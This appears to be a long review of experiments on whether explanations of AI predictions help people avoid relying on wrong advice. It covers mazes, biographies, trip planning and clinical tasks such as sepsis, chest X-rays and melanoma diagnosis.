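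A drop in overreliance is not always an improvement, because people who reject everything the AI suggests will never overrely on it. That does not seem to have happened here, since on large mazes people who saw the route also chose the correct exit more often than people who saw only the prediction. Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it is one of the few cases in which adding an explanation to the prediction has improved accuracy.

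### Harder explanations, obvious errors and higher pay

If the highlighted route helps because it is easy to check, a route that is tedious to check should help less. In Study 2, another 170 people received the same routes as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which they had to trace through the maze step by step. They overrelied more than people with highlighted routes on both medium and large mazes, and about as much as people with no explanation. Both explanations contained the same information, so the difference most likely comes from the effort of checking it.

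Study 3 instead made errors as obvious as possible. In one new version, the highlighting stopped at the wall that a wrong route crossed, and in another it continued past the wall in blue. None of the people who saw the blue highlighting accepted a wrong exit, but there were only 15 of them, and each saw only about three wrong predictions. The blue line also marked the mistake in addition to explaining the prediction. A real system that could detect where its own route went wrong could correct the answer instead.

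In Study 4, 114 participants solved large mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied less when they were paid more, as expected from the cost-benefit argument. The effect was smaller than that of the highlighted route in the same study, but a payment larger than 50 cents might have had more effect.

Study 5 measured how much people valued the explanations. Its 76 participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's prediction, or fewer credits, starting at 50, for solving it with a prediction and an explanation. After each choice, the offer moved up or down toward the amount at which the participant valued both options equally. Someone who ended at 70 credits was willing to give up 30 for the explanation. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on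 small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

People therefore valued the route more for medium mazes, even though Study 1 had found no clear reduction in overreliance for mazes of that size. The two results are compatible if the route mainly saved people work they would otherwise have done themselves. The results also mean that when users like an explanation, this is poor evidence that it prevents errors.

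### Guessing professions from biographies

Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of work roughly constant and varied how hard it was to choose an answer. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A model's prediction appeared above each biography. About half of the participants also saw highlighting on the words that counted most for and against the prediction.

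To measure decision difficulty, Zhang and colleagues looked at how far people agreed with each other when they had no advice:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The 0.2 is the lowest possible share for the most popular of five answers. If everyone chooses "surgeon", the difficulty is 0. If 60% do, it is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If the answers are spread evenly, it is 1. The score does not depend on whether the popular answer is right, so a biography that misleads everyone in the same way would count as easy.

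The analysis used 14 biographies that the model had classified wrongly, with difficulties from 0.1 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues had first shown a larger set to 12 volunteers and dropped every biography on which the volunteers' most common answer was the same as the model's wrong one. This makes the analysis less likely to count a shared mistake as overreliance. Each participant classified nine of the 14 biographies alone, and later saw the other five with the model's wrong advice, mixed in with another 14 that the model had classified correctly.

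People accepted more wrong advice as the decisions became harder, whether or not they saw highlighted words. On easy biographies, people with highlighting accepted less wrong advice than people without it. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies they accepted slightly more. The effect of highlighting on agreement with wrong advice depended significantly on difficulty (interaction odds ratio 0.11, p = 0.039). From the bottom of the difficulty scale to the top, the ratio of the odds of accepting wrong advice without highlighting to the odds with it fell about ninefold.

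The result is fragile in some respects. The same test was not significant for accuracy, or how often people chose the correct profession despite the wrong advice (p = 0.118). When Zhang and colleagues sorted the biographies into easy, medium and hard groups and compared each with people's unaided answers, the two kinds of advice did not differ significantly in any group. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is also wide, from 0.02 to 0.64. The result also depends on only 14 texts, so a few unusual biographies could have a large influence.

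Zhang and colleagues did not expect this result either. They thought that explanations would make no difference to easy decisions, because people could make those without help, and would increase overreliance on difficult ones. Instead, wrong advice misled some participants even on the easiest biographies. Highlighting reduced the harm, but even with it, people who saw wrong advice still did worse than people who had no advice. The increase in overreliance on the hardest biographies was only a trend.

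Participants seem to have been largely unaware of these influences. In an optional survey that 91 of them answered, neither difficulty nor highlighting significantly affected how much people said they had thought about the AI's prediction.

### Knowledge of the subject

A person who knows more about a subject has more to check an explanation against. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared two tasks that differ in how much people know about them. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they had more prior knowledge of the defendant task. They were laypeople, so this knowledge was familiarity rather than professional expertise.

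Each participant made 32 predictions in the two-step design. A control group saw only the model's prediction. The other groups also saw one of four types of explanation: how important each feature was to the model in general, how much each feature contributed to that particular prediction, similar past cases, or a counterfactual, which shows what would have to be different for the prediction to change.

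According to the summary by Zhang and colleagues, showing people the contributions of individual features led them to rely on the model more appropriately in the task about defendants but not in the one about forests. The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments and evaluates each explanation by whether it helps people understand the model, recognize when the model is uncertain, and adjust their trust accordingly. Many explanations did none of these things on tasks that people knew little about, but feature contributions did more of them on tasks that people knew more about, even when the model was complex.

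This makes sense if people check feature contributions against what they already believe. Most people have some idea whether a long criminal record should raise the predicted risk of another offense, but few know whether a particular elevation should favor spruce, so a list of contributions gives them little to object to. However, the tasks also differ in many other ways, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a task can be easy or hard regardless of what the user knows about the subject. For example, predicting whether someone will reoffend is uncertain for everyone, even if the subject feels familiar.

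### Explanations that leave some of the work to the user

Cognitive forcing tries to make people think harder about advice by giving them less help, for example by making them wait for the advice or commit to an answer first. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tests a version that shows people only part of an explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested answer, with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

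Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This counts against the idea that people ignore explanations unless something forces them to think. It also adds two tasks to the short list on which explanations have reduced overreliance. A layperson can check the answers to both with some effort. A reader can see whether a corrected sentence is right. Checking that a path is the shortest takes longer, because the user has to rule out the alternatives, but it requires only addition.

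People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy demanding thinking, gained more from the explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern on large mazes and found no good evidence of one. An unplanned analysis suggested that on medium mazes, people who enjoy such thinking gained less. Personality may affect who uses an explanation, but these studies give conflicting evidence about how.

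Task difficulty also mattered. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) describes how participants engaged when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. De Jong considers this consistent with people weighing effort against benefit. If they do, explanations may help more on harder tasks only up to a point. A partial explanation leaves the user with work to do, and when that work becomes too hard, relying on the AI is again the easiest choice. A highlighted maze route leaves so little work that even the largest mazes in the experiments may not have reached this limit.

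### Why the maze and biography results differ

Explanations helped on the hardest mazes and on the easiest biographies. The most likely reason is that people can check an exit by following the highlighted route, even if they could not have found it themselves, while highlighted words do not prove what someone's profession is.

Suppose a biography mentions patients, research and students, and the model predicts "physician" because of the word "patients". A reader who can tell from the rest of the text that the person is a psychologist will see from the highlighting that the model relied too much on one word. But the highlighting won't help a reader who is undecided between physician, professor and psychologist, because "patients" fits more than one of them. If anything, it draws attention to the evidence for the model's answer, which could be why agreement with wrong advice rose faster among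 people who saw the highlighting.

The cost-benefit argument predicts that explanations won't help on easy tasks, but Zhang and colleagues found that they did. In the maze study, people given only predictions overrelied much less on small mazes than on medium ones, so there was less overreliance for a route to reduce. On easy biographies, wrong advice still misled some people. They could have worked out the answer, but perhaps did not read closely enough when each correct answer earned them a penny. Seeing an irrelevant word highlighted may have made them look again. If so, an explanation can help with an easy decision by prompting people to use knowledge they already have, rather than by saving them a long search.

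The apartment experiments show that people can follow a model's reasoning without being able to check its answer. With two visible weights, anyone could recompute the predicted price, and participants became better at predicting the model's price. But the calculation was correct even when the price was absurd. To catch the error, people had to look beyond the weights and consider who would pay an extra $700,000 for two more bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment. The weights may have drawn their attention away from the bedroom count, whereas the highlighting in the mazes drew people's attention to the wall where the route failed.

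This account fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly. The maze and biography experiments differ in both their explanations and their kind of difficulty, so either difference could explain the results. A better test would use one task with both kinds of difficulty, and give some people evidence for the answer and others only a description of what the model used. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed only the biographies on which the model was wrong. If highlighting had made people more suspicious of the model in general, it would have produced the same benefit on easy biographies, but people would also have rejected more good advice.

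## How clinical decisions differ from simple prediction tasks

Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure. A model estimates a 30% risk that she has sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs caused by an infection, and a doctor has to decide whether to start antibiotics. This decision is very different from pricing an apartment from eight facts on a screen. Some of the differences make an explanation more helpful, and others make it less helpful.

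Most experiments use tasks that are more like the apartment example. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 127 articles about people making decisions with AI and found that most of the tasks required only a small or moderate amount of information. Some researchers had chosen a task because data were plentiful or because an earlier study had used it. Tasks can also be complex because they take many steps or because the information changes along the way. Treating sepsis involves both, since the doctor examines the patient, orders blood tests and interprets them while the patient may be getting worse. If explanations help more on complex tasks, they should be more useful for treating sepsis than for the apartment task, provided that the doctor can still check them quickly.

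### What the doctor knows

Medical training should make some explanations more useful, because a doctor can spot an implausible reason more easily than the laypeople who priced apartments could. But a doctor who would have caught the model's mistake anyway gains nothing from the explanation, and some doctors may not read it. In *Living in the Age of AI*, Salimzadeh (2024) cites studies in which experts relied on what they already knew while novices looked for more information.

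Wang and Yin's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar topics supports the idea that knowledge makes explanations more useful, but all of their participants were laypeople. Training also affects how accurate people are relative to the model. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, warns that people may rely on AI more from the start when a task is hard for them, so results from such tasks may not apply where people outperform the AI. The apartment model was more accurate than its users, but a sepsis model may not be more accurate than an experienced doctor.

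The doctor also has facts that the model lacks. The woman may have had a seizure in the ambulance, which can raise lactate without any infection. If the explanation lists high lactate as the main reason for the 30% risk, the doctor knows to discount that estimate. If the doctor saw only the 30% figure, she couldn't tell whether lactate had affected it. Explanations that list what the model used should therefore help more when the user has information the model lacks.

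The apartment experiments came close to testing whether people can account for information a model leaves out, because participants could see a bedroom count that the two-feature model did not use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people the model's weights did not help them correct for the omission. Doctors may do better, because a seizure is harder to overlook than a bedroom count and doctors know that seizures raise lactate.

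### When the right answer is unclear

A predicted apartment price can be checked against the sale price, but no single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), an international guideline, divides cases into definite, probable, possible and unlikely sepsis. In a possible case, another diagnosis is also likely. Treatment makes the answer even less clear. If a patient gets antibiotics and recovers, the antibiotics may have cured her, or she may have had a virus that would have passed anyway.

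This should make explanations less useful, because the doctor has less to check them against. In the biography experiment, highlighting lost its benefit as the decisions became harder. But treatment also creates model errors that an explanation could expose. Suppose doctors immediately give antibiotics to anyone on chemotherapy who has a fever, so few of these patients die. A model that learned from those records may treat chemotherapy as a sign of low risk. A doctor who saw chemotherapy listed as a reason for a low risk score would know that something was wrong, but couldn't tell from the score alone.

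Unclear outcomes also make reliance harder to measure, because researchers can't count how often doctors accept wrong advice without knowing which advice was wrong. Hospital trials can avoid this problem by measuring what happens to patients. Prescott and colleagues describe a trial with 60,055 patients in which electronic alerts, combined with staff education and feedback, reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by about 15%. But a result like this does not show whether doctors followed the right alerts, or what an explanation would have added.

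### Diagnosis and prognosis

In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) tested how uncertainty affects reliance on AI advice. They asked 258 online participants to choose the quickest and cheapest route for a trip, with advice from an AI system. In the "diagnostic" version, the trip started right away and participants had exact information. In the "prognostic" version, the trip was two weeks away and participants had ranges, estimates and probabilities, such as a low chance of rain. Participants had to consider four, eight or twelve factors. Each planned three trips under one of the six combinations of version and number of factors. They answered before and after seeing the advice, which was wrong for one of the three trips.

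| Measure | Diagnostic | Prognostic | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 72% | 60% | < 0.001 |
| Accuracy when the first answer differed from the advice | 56% | 45% | 0.04 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

When the trip was uncertain, people corrected more of their wrong first answers after right advice. They may also have given up more right answers after wrong advice, but that difference was not significant, and each participant saw wrong advice only once. Their ratings of trust in the AI did not change significantly.

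Complexity had a similar effect. With twelve factors instead of four, accuracy fell from 79% to 61% and relative self-reliance from 0.64 to 0.38. With twelve factors, however, people handled disagreements with the AI better when the trip was uncertain than when it was not. Salimzadeh and colleagues suggest that these participants stopped trying to judge for themselves and followed the AI, so their accuracy approached the AI's 67%. That can be a sensible strategy, but explanations are meant to help people judge each case.

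Everyone in this experiment saw visual and written explanations, so it can't show whether explanations help more or less when a task is uncertain. The names of the two versions can also mislead, because a medical diagnosis rarely comes with complete and exact information. Deciding whether the woman has sepsis is more like planning the trip two weeks ahead.

*Guided By AI* (2024) summarizes an experiment on forecasting college admissions that comes closer to testing transparency under uncertainty. It reports that showing people how uncertain the model was helped them use its predictions appropriately when uncertainty was low, but had no significant effect on their trust when uncertainty was high. However, such a display is closer to a confidence score than to an explanation.

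### Unequal errors and further tests

An estimate that is $100,000 too high is about as bad as one that is $100,000 too low. With sepsis, a missed case can kill the patient, while unnecessary antibiotics usually do less harm, though they can cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Suppose that failing to treat a patient with sepsis is nine times as bad as treating a patient without it. If p is the probability of sepsis, the doctor should treat when

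9 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 10%. At a risk of 30%, the doctor should treat the woman even though she probably doesn't have sepsis. An explanation changes that decision only if it gives the doctor reason to put the risk below 10%. Explanations should therefore matter most for patients near the threshold and make little difference to the rest.

Accuracy is a poor measure of whether explanations help because it counts both kinds of error equally. Explanations might lead doctors to miss ten fewer cases of sepsis and to treat ten more patients unnecessarily. Accuracy would stay the same, but the explanations would have done a lot of good if a missed case does much more harm than an unnecessary treatment. The maze and biography experiments paid participants the same amount for every correct answer, so they don't show how people use explanations when one error is much worse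 than the other.

The doctor can also order another test before deciding. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guidance generally calls for antibiotics within an hour, but when sepsis is only possible, doctors can first investigate quickly and then treat within three hours. In CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*, intensive care unit director Kathryn Pendleton describes this as a move away from insisting on treatment within the first hour and toward a risk-based approach.

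If the doctor can order a test, an explanation can help by suggesting what to check, even if it doesn't settle whether the advice is right. If the 30% prediction depends mainly on one lactate result, the doctor can repeat the measurement. Being able to test further should make explanations more useful than they are in experiments where participants have to answer immediately. But a doctor who was going to repeat the test anyway may learn little from the explanation. An experiment that doesn't offer further tests can't detect either effect.

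### High stakes and a heavy workload

In the maze experiments, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. The high stakes in medicine may not make doctors check advice more carefully in the same way. The participants received the money themselves and had only one maze at a time to think about. When a doctor makes a mistake, the patient suffers the harm and the doctor may never find out. Checking advice also leaves the doctor less time for other patients.

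That last difference could cancel out the effect of high stakes. In the cost-benefit argument, a more valuable answer makes checking more worthwhile because checking takes no more effort than before. But if a doctor would otherwise spend the five minutes it takes to check one patient's score on someone equally ill, the value of what the doctor gives up rises along with the value of the answer. The doctor may then have no more reason to check than someone solving mazes for a penny.

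Time pressure could still make a quick explanation valuable. In the earlier example of a complex task, relying on the model gave 80% accuracy. Working alone and checking the explanation each gave 95%, but took 0.40 and 0.05 units of effort. Suppose a right answer is worth 10, and multiply the cost of effort by k to represent a heavier workload:

working alone beats relying when 9.5 − 0.40k > 8, or k < 3.75

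checking beats relying when 9.5 − 0.05k > 8, or k < 30

When time pressure is below 3.75, the doctor works through the case even without an explanation. Between 3.75 and 30, a doctor without an explanation relies on the model, while a doctor with one checks it and is right 95% of the time instead of 80%. Above 30, the doctor relies on the model either way. Some time pressure should therefore increase the benefit of an explanation, and extreme pressure should remove it. If the explanation is long and written, checking stops being worthwhile at a much lower level of time pressure.

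This calculation assumes that people check whenever checking is worth the effort, but the trip-planning experiment gives some reason to doubt that. Salimzadeh reports that on the most complex trips, participants tended to decide within about twenty seconds of seeing the advice, without carefully going back over the information. The apartment, maze and biography experiments did not vary time pressure.

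Doctors are also legally and morally responsible for their decisions. This might make them check a model's advice more carefully, or make them reluctant to overrule it, because that could be hard to defend if the patient died. An explanation gives doctors reasons to write in the patient's record, which may make the advice easier to follow whether or not it is right. If the explanation looks weak, it may instead give them grounds for overruling the model.

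Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being a patient while a technician performed an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants rated the technician lower after an error, even when AI had helped to correct it. When the researchers combined these results with data from 157 people who had judged an academic adviser, they found no systematic difference in the effect of errors, although the medical task had higher stakes. Professionals seem to still be blamed for their mistakes when AI helps to correct them. The study doesn't show whether high stakes make doctors check more, because participants judged someone else's work rather than deciding whether to accept advice.

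### Using the same tool for months

A doctor may see scores from the same sepsis model for years, while a participant in an online experiment might price only a dozen apartments. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of advice from algorithms, more than half of them in medicine. The median number of decisions per person was 28, and only 51 trials examined whether the effect of the advice changed with use or persisted after the advice stopped.

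Wang and Baiocchi divide the effect of long use into two parts:

effect after long use = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect of advice is the difference between people getting it for the first time and people who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have had the advice all along and people just starting to get it. The same method works for explanations if every group sees the predictions.

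Suppose that after six months, doctors who have seen only predictions accept 40% of wrong advice, doctors who have just started to see explanations accept 30%, and doctors who have seen explanations throughout accept 45%. The immediate effect of explanations is a 10-point drop in overreliance, which is all that researchers would observe in a single short session. The habituation effect is a 15-point rise, so in the long run explanations increase overreliance by 5 points.

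With repeated use, explanations may teach doctors which kinds of patients the model gets wrong, but only if they find out when it was wrong, which is often impossible with sepsis. Doctors may also stop reading explanations that have never changed their minds.

In some trials, people see the advice on a random half of their cases, so they never get fully used to it. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error in the trial's estimate, using a simple model in which people agree with the advice more often as they see more of it. Suppose the advice answers a yes-or-no question and is right 80% of the time, and full exposure would eventually raise agreement by 20 percentage points. Seeing the advice on half of their cases raises people's agreement by only 10 points. Of the 10 missing points, 8 would have corrected errors and 2 would have introduced them, so the trial understates the long-run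 gain in accuracy by 6 points.

How often a tool gives advice also matters. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people responded more to an algorithm's advice when they received it less often. An alert for one patient in fifty may therefore influence doctors more than a score for every patient, though they may not pay more attention to its explanation.

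Judges who decide on bail and social workers who decide on child protection also use the same tools repeatedly and know facts that the model lacks, and some of their errors do much more harm than others. Their decisions can also prevent anyone from learning the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Wang and Baiocchi mention a field experiment on bail that found no evidence that earlier advice affected a judge's later decisions, though the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

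## Experiments in which clinicians diagnose from images

Clinicians should be better than laypeople at catching a model's mistakes, because they can recognize reasons that make no medical sense. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, by giving hospital clinicians some wrong predictions that were based on such reasons. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

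Clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, lab results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two cases without the model and six with its predictions. About half of the clinicians saw only the predictions. The rest also saw a heat map over the X-ray, marking the areas the model had used most.

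The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six cases and from a model that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased for the other three. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far the models moved them from that baseline, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

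| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps | Difference made by heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) | +1.5 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) | +2.3 points (−2.7 to 7.2) |

With the heat maps, clinicians regained about a fifth of the accuracy they had lost to the biased model, though this gain could be due to chance. The interval includes both a slight further loss of accuracy and a recovery of more than half of what was lost, but a full recovery is very unlikely.

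Small differences like these could still matter to a hospital. On these estimates, predictions alone would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of cases got biased predictions (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With heat maps, the limit would be about 33% (4.4 ÷ 13.5). The experiment was too small to show whether heat maps really raise the limit.

### Why the heat maps did not warn clinicians

A heat map can work as a warning only if the clinician draws several conclusions from it. If it highlights the collarbones and spine of an 85-year-old, the clinician has to know that the colored areas influenced the prediction, notice that they lie outside the lungs, and infer that the model is responding to something other than pneumonia. The heat map does not identify that other factor as age. Jabbour similarly said in the university's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it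 is meant to communicate.

Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Someone unaware of this may take an odd heat map for a display glitch, or assume that the model has found a subtle sign that people miss. The researchers also suggested that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that text might work better than images. A sentence saying that the model predicts pneumonia because the patient is over 80 would be much harder to misread than a heat map.

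People can also miss a model's bad reason for a diagnosis when they look at a heat map, because they tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that the highlighted area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark as well as a suspicious feature of the mole.

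A clinician who notices that a heat map looks wrong can't conclude that the prediction is wrong. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed 12 British radiographers X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders, followed by a model's heat maps and then its prediction of normal or abnormal. The radiographers agreed with the prediction on 26 of 30 examinations, but on abnormal examinations they disagreed with the heat map 45.8% of the time. They trusted the system less when they disagreed with it, but hardly ever said its output would change their diagnosis.

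If heat maps often look wrong when the prediction is right, they give too many false alarms. Suppose a model is wrong in 15% of cases. Its heat map looks odd in 80% of those cases, but also in 45% of the cases where the model is right. Then

share of odd heat maps with a wrong prediction = (0.15 × 0.80) ÷ (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.45) ≈ 24%

A clinician who rejected the advice whenever the heat map looked odd would reject about three right answers for every wrong one. If heat maps looked odd in only 5% of the cases where the model was right, about 74% of the rejected answers would be wrong, and the warning would be worth acting on. Clinicians who have learned from experience to ignore odd heat maps may therefore be sensible to do so, until they use a model like Jabbour's.

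### Marked regions and example images

The choice of explanation affects how readily clinicians accept advice. In 2024, a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University compared two explanation formats with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians from internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists had actually prepared the advice and the explanations. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two.

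Half of the design marked the abnormal area with boxes. The other half used an example image, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

| Advice | Accuracy with marked regions | Accuracy with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians were more accurate with marked regions when the advice was right. When it was wrong, most physicians misdiagnosed with either format, and the small difference between formats was not significant. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

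The experiment had no control condition in which physicians saw only the prediction, so the gap may have arisen because marked regions raised accuracy or because example images lowered it. A distracting example from another patient could plausibly make a physician doubt a correct diagnosis.

Physicians also decided faster with marked regions, spending about 19 seconds with the advice instead of 23. The team combined speed and agreement into a measure of "simple trust", its term for relying on advice without verifying it. Marked regions increased quick agreement with wrong advice as well as with right advice, which fits the explanation that they persuaded physicians better than the explanation that they made the advice easier to check.

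Overall accuracy would hide this problem. Taken at face value, the four percentages imply that marked regions lead to higher overall accuracy unless more than three-quarters of the advice is wrong, so any reasonably accurate model will seem to benefit from the more persuasive format. The physicians did not notice the effect either, since they rated the advice about equally useful in both formats.

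### Adding an explanation to the same prediction

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared advice with and without an explanation. In the experiment, 223 physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each accompanied by written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For half the cases, arrows on the image also pointed to the abnormality. Some physicians read that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

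The arrows improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists' accuracy improved by 3.41 points, which was not significant (p = 0.120). These results cover six of the eight cases, because one case had no abnormality to point to and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

All of the advice was correct, so Gaube and colleagues counted a physician's diagnosis as accurate whenever it matched the advice. Arrows would raise this score whether they helped physicians verify the advice or only made it look more convincing. The experiment therefore shows that arrows can reduce underreliance, but not how they affect overreliance.

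Other experiments used real models that were sometimes wrong, and mostly found smaller effects. The table gives average accuracy, except for fetal age, where it gives the average error.

| Task | Clinicians | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading brain MRIs | 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Diagnosing melanoma | 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
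| Diagnosing melanoma, with eye tracking | 76 dermatologists | Not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Estimating fetal age | 10 clinicians | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

The prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the neurosurgeons' six-point gain, and the heat map for the other 0.8.

In the first of the melanoma experiments, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tried to give dermatologists a better explanation than a heat map. Their model looks for features that dermatologists already use to tell melanomas from harmless moles, such as gray patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names each feature and outlines where it is, so the dermatologist can check for it there.

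The 0.9-point gain in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.34). Agreement with the model rose significantly, from 77.1% to 79.5%. When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, although that increase could be due to chance. Confidence and trust rose much more clearly, by about 12% and 18%. A review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, likewise finds that marked regions improve clinicians' opinions of a system more clearly than their decisions.

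In the later experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked dermatologists' eyes while they judged 16 images, first with only an AI's predictions and then with explanations as well. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations (p = 0.013), a better result than in the earlier experiment. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

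Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from the earlier experiment. The new model was more accurate, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. The system also showed only the feature it detected with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier one listed every feature it detected, including low-confidence ones. Similarly, people in the apartment experiments did worst when they saw all eight of the model's weights.

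In both melanoma experiments, participants saw the explanations last, on images they had already judged with predictions alone. Some of the gain may come from practice or a second look at the images. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that physicians rarely remember medical images, but a second look can help even someone who has forgotten the first. A group that saw the predictions twice without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from the explanations.

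The earlier melanoma experiment showed the model's confidence in the explanation phase but not in the prediction phase, so the effects of confidence and explanations can't be separated. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), a study of breast cancer images, avoids this problem by showing clinicians first only a diagnosis, then probabilities as well, and then the location of the tumor.

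*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also tests the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction. In its medical experiment, radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the AI's output with or without a heat map, so practice could not favor either group. The study found that explanations improved performance. A heat map should work well for this task because radiologists can easily check a marked spot.

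Radiologists benefited less in an experiment on lung nodules, small spots that may or may not be cancer. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024), 20 radiologists assessed seven CT scans, first without AI advice and then with it. All of them saw the nodules the AI found, its assessment of each and its confidence. Half also saw each nodule's size, solidity, margins and location, given as reasons for the assessment.

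The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments. However, participants changed their estimate of the cancer risk in only 32 of 140 assessments, so the study could have detected only a large difference. Trust in the system fell significantly among radiologists who saw the reasons. Ewals and colleagues think this happened because the listed features did not always support the verdict. If participants noticed the mismatch, they were using the explanations as advocates of explanations hope, but they could not learn from them how the AI had reached its verdict, because two radiologists had written the features by hand.

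People can also differ widely from the average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from its training data, much as a clinician might think that a fetus looks like one they have seen at 30 weeks.

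The model's predictions reduced the average error by almost eight days. The explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not significant (p = 0.6). One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, with a definition suited to numerical answers. Participants relied appropriately if they used the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, or didn't use it when it was further away. They did so in 65.8% of cases with predictions and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference. With explanations, participants underrelied more than twice as often as they overrelied. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so most participants would have been more accurate if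 they had always followed it.

### Whether explanations helped more on hard cases

Results for individual cases in the two chest X-ray experiments give some support to the idea that explanations help more when the task is hard. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, one case was much harder than the rest. The arrows seemed to help even the radiologists considerably on that case, although they made little difference to radiologists on the others.

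In the Johns Hopkins experiment, the hardest case was a rib fracture. When the advice was correct, 64% of physicians who saw a marked region diagnosed the fracture correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw an example image. The next largest gap, 97% against 80%, was for a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The hernia also had the second-lowest accuracy among physicians who saw example images. On each of the other six cases, the gap was at most nine points.

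A fractured rib, like the path through a large maze, is hard to find. A physician may easily overlook it among two dozen ribs but can recognize it once a box marks the location. The pattern therefore fits the argument about task complexity.

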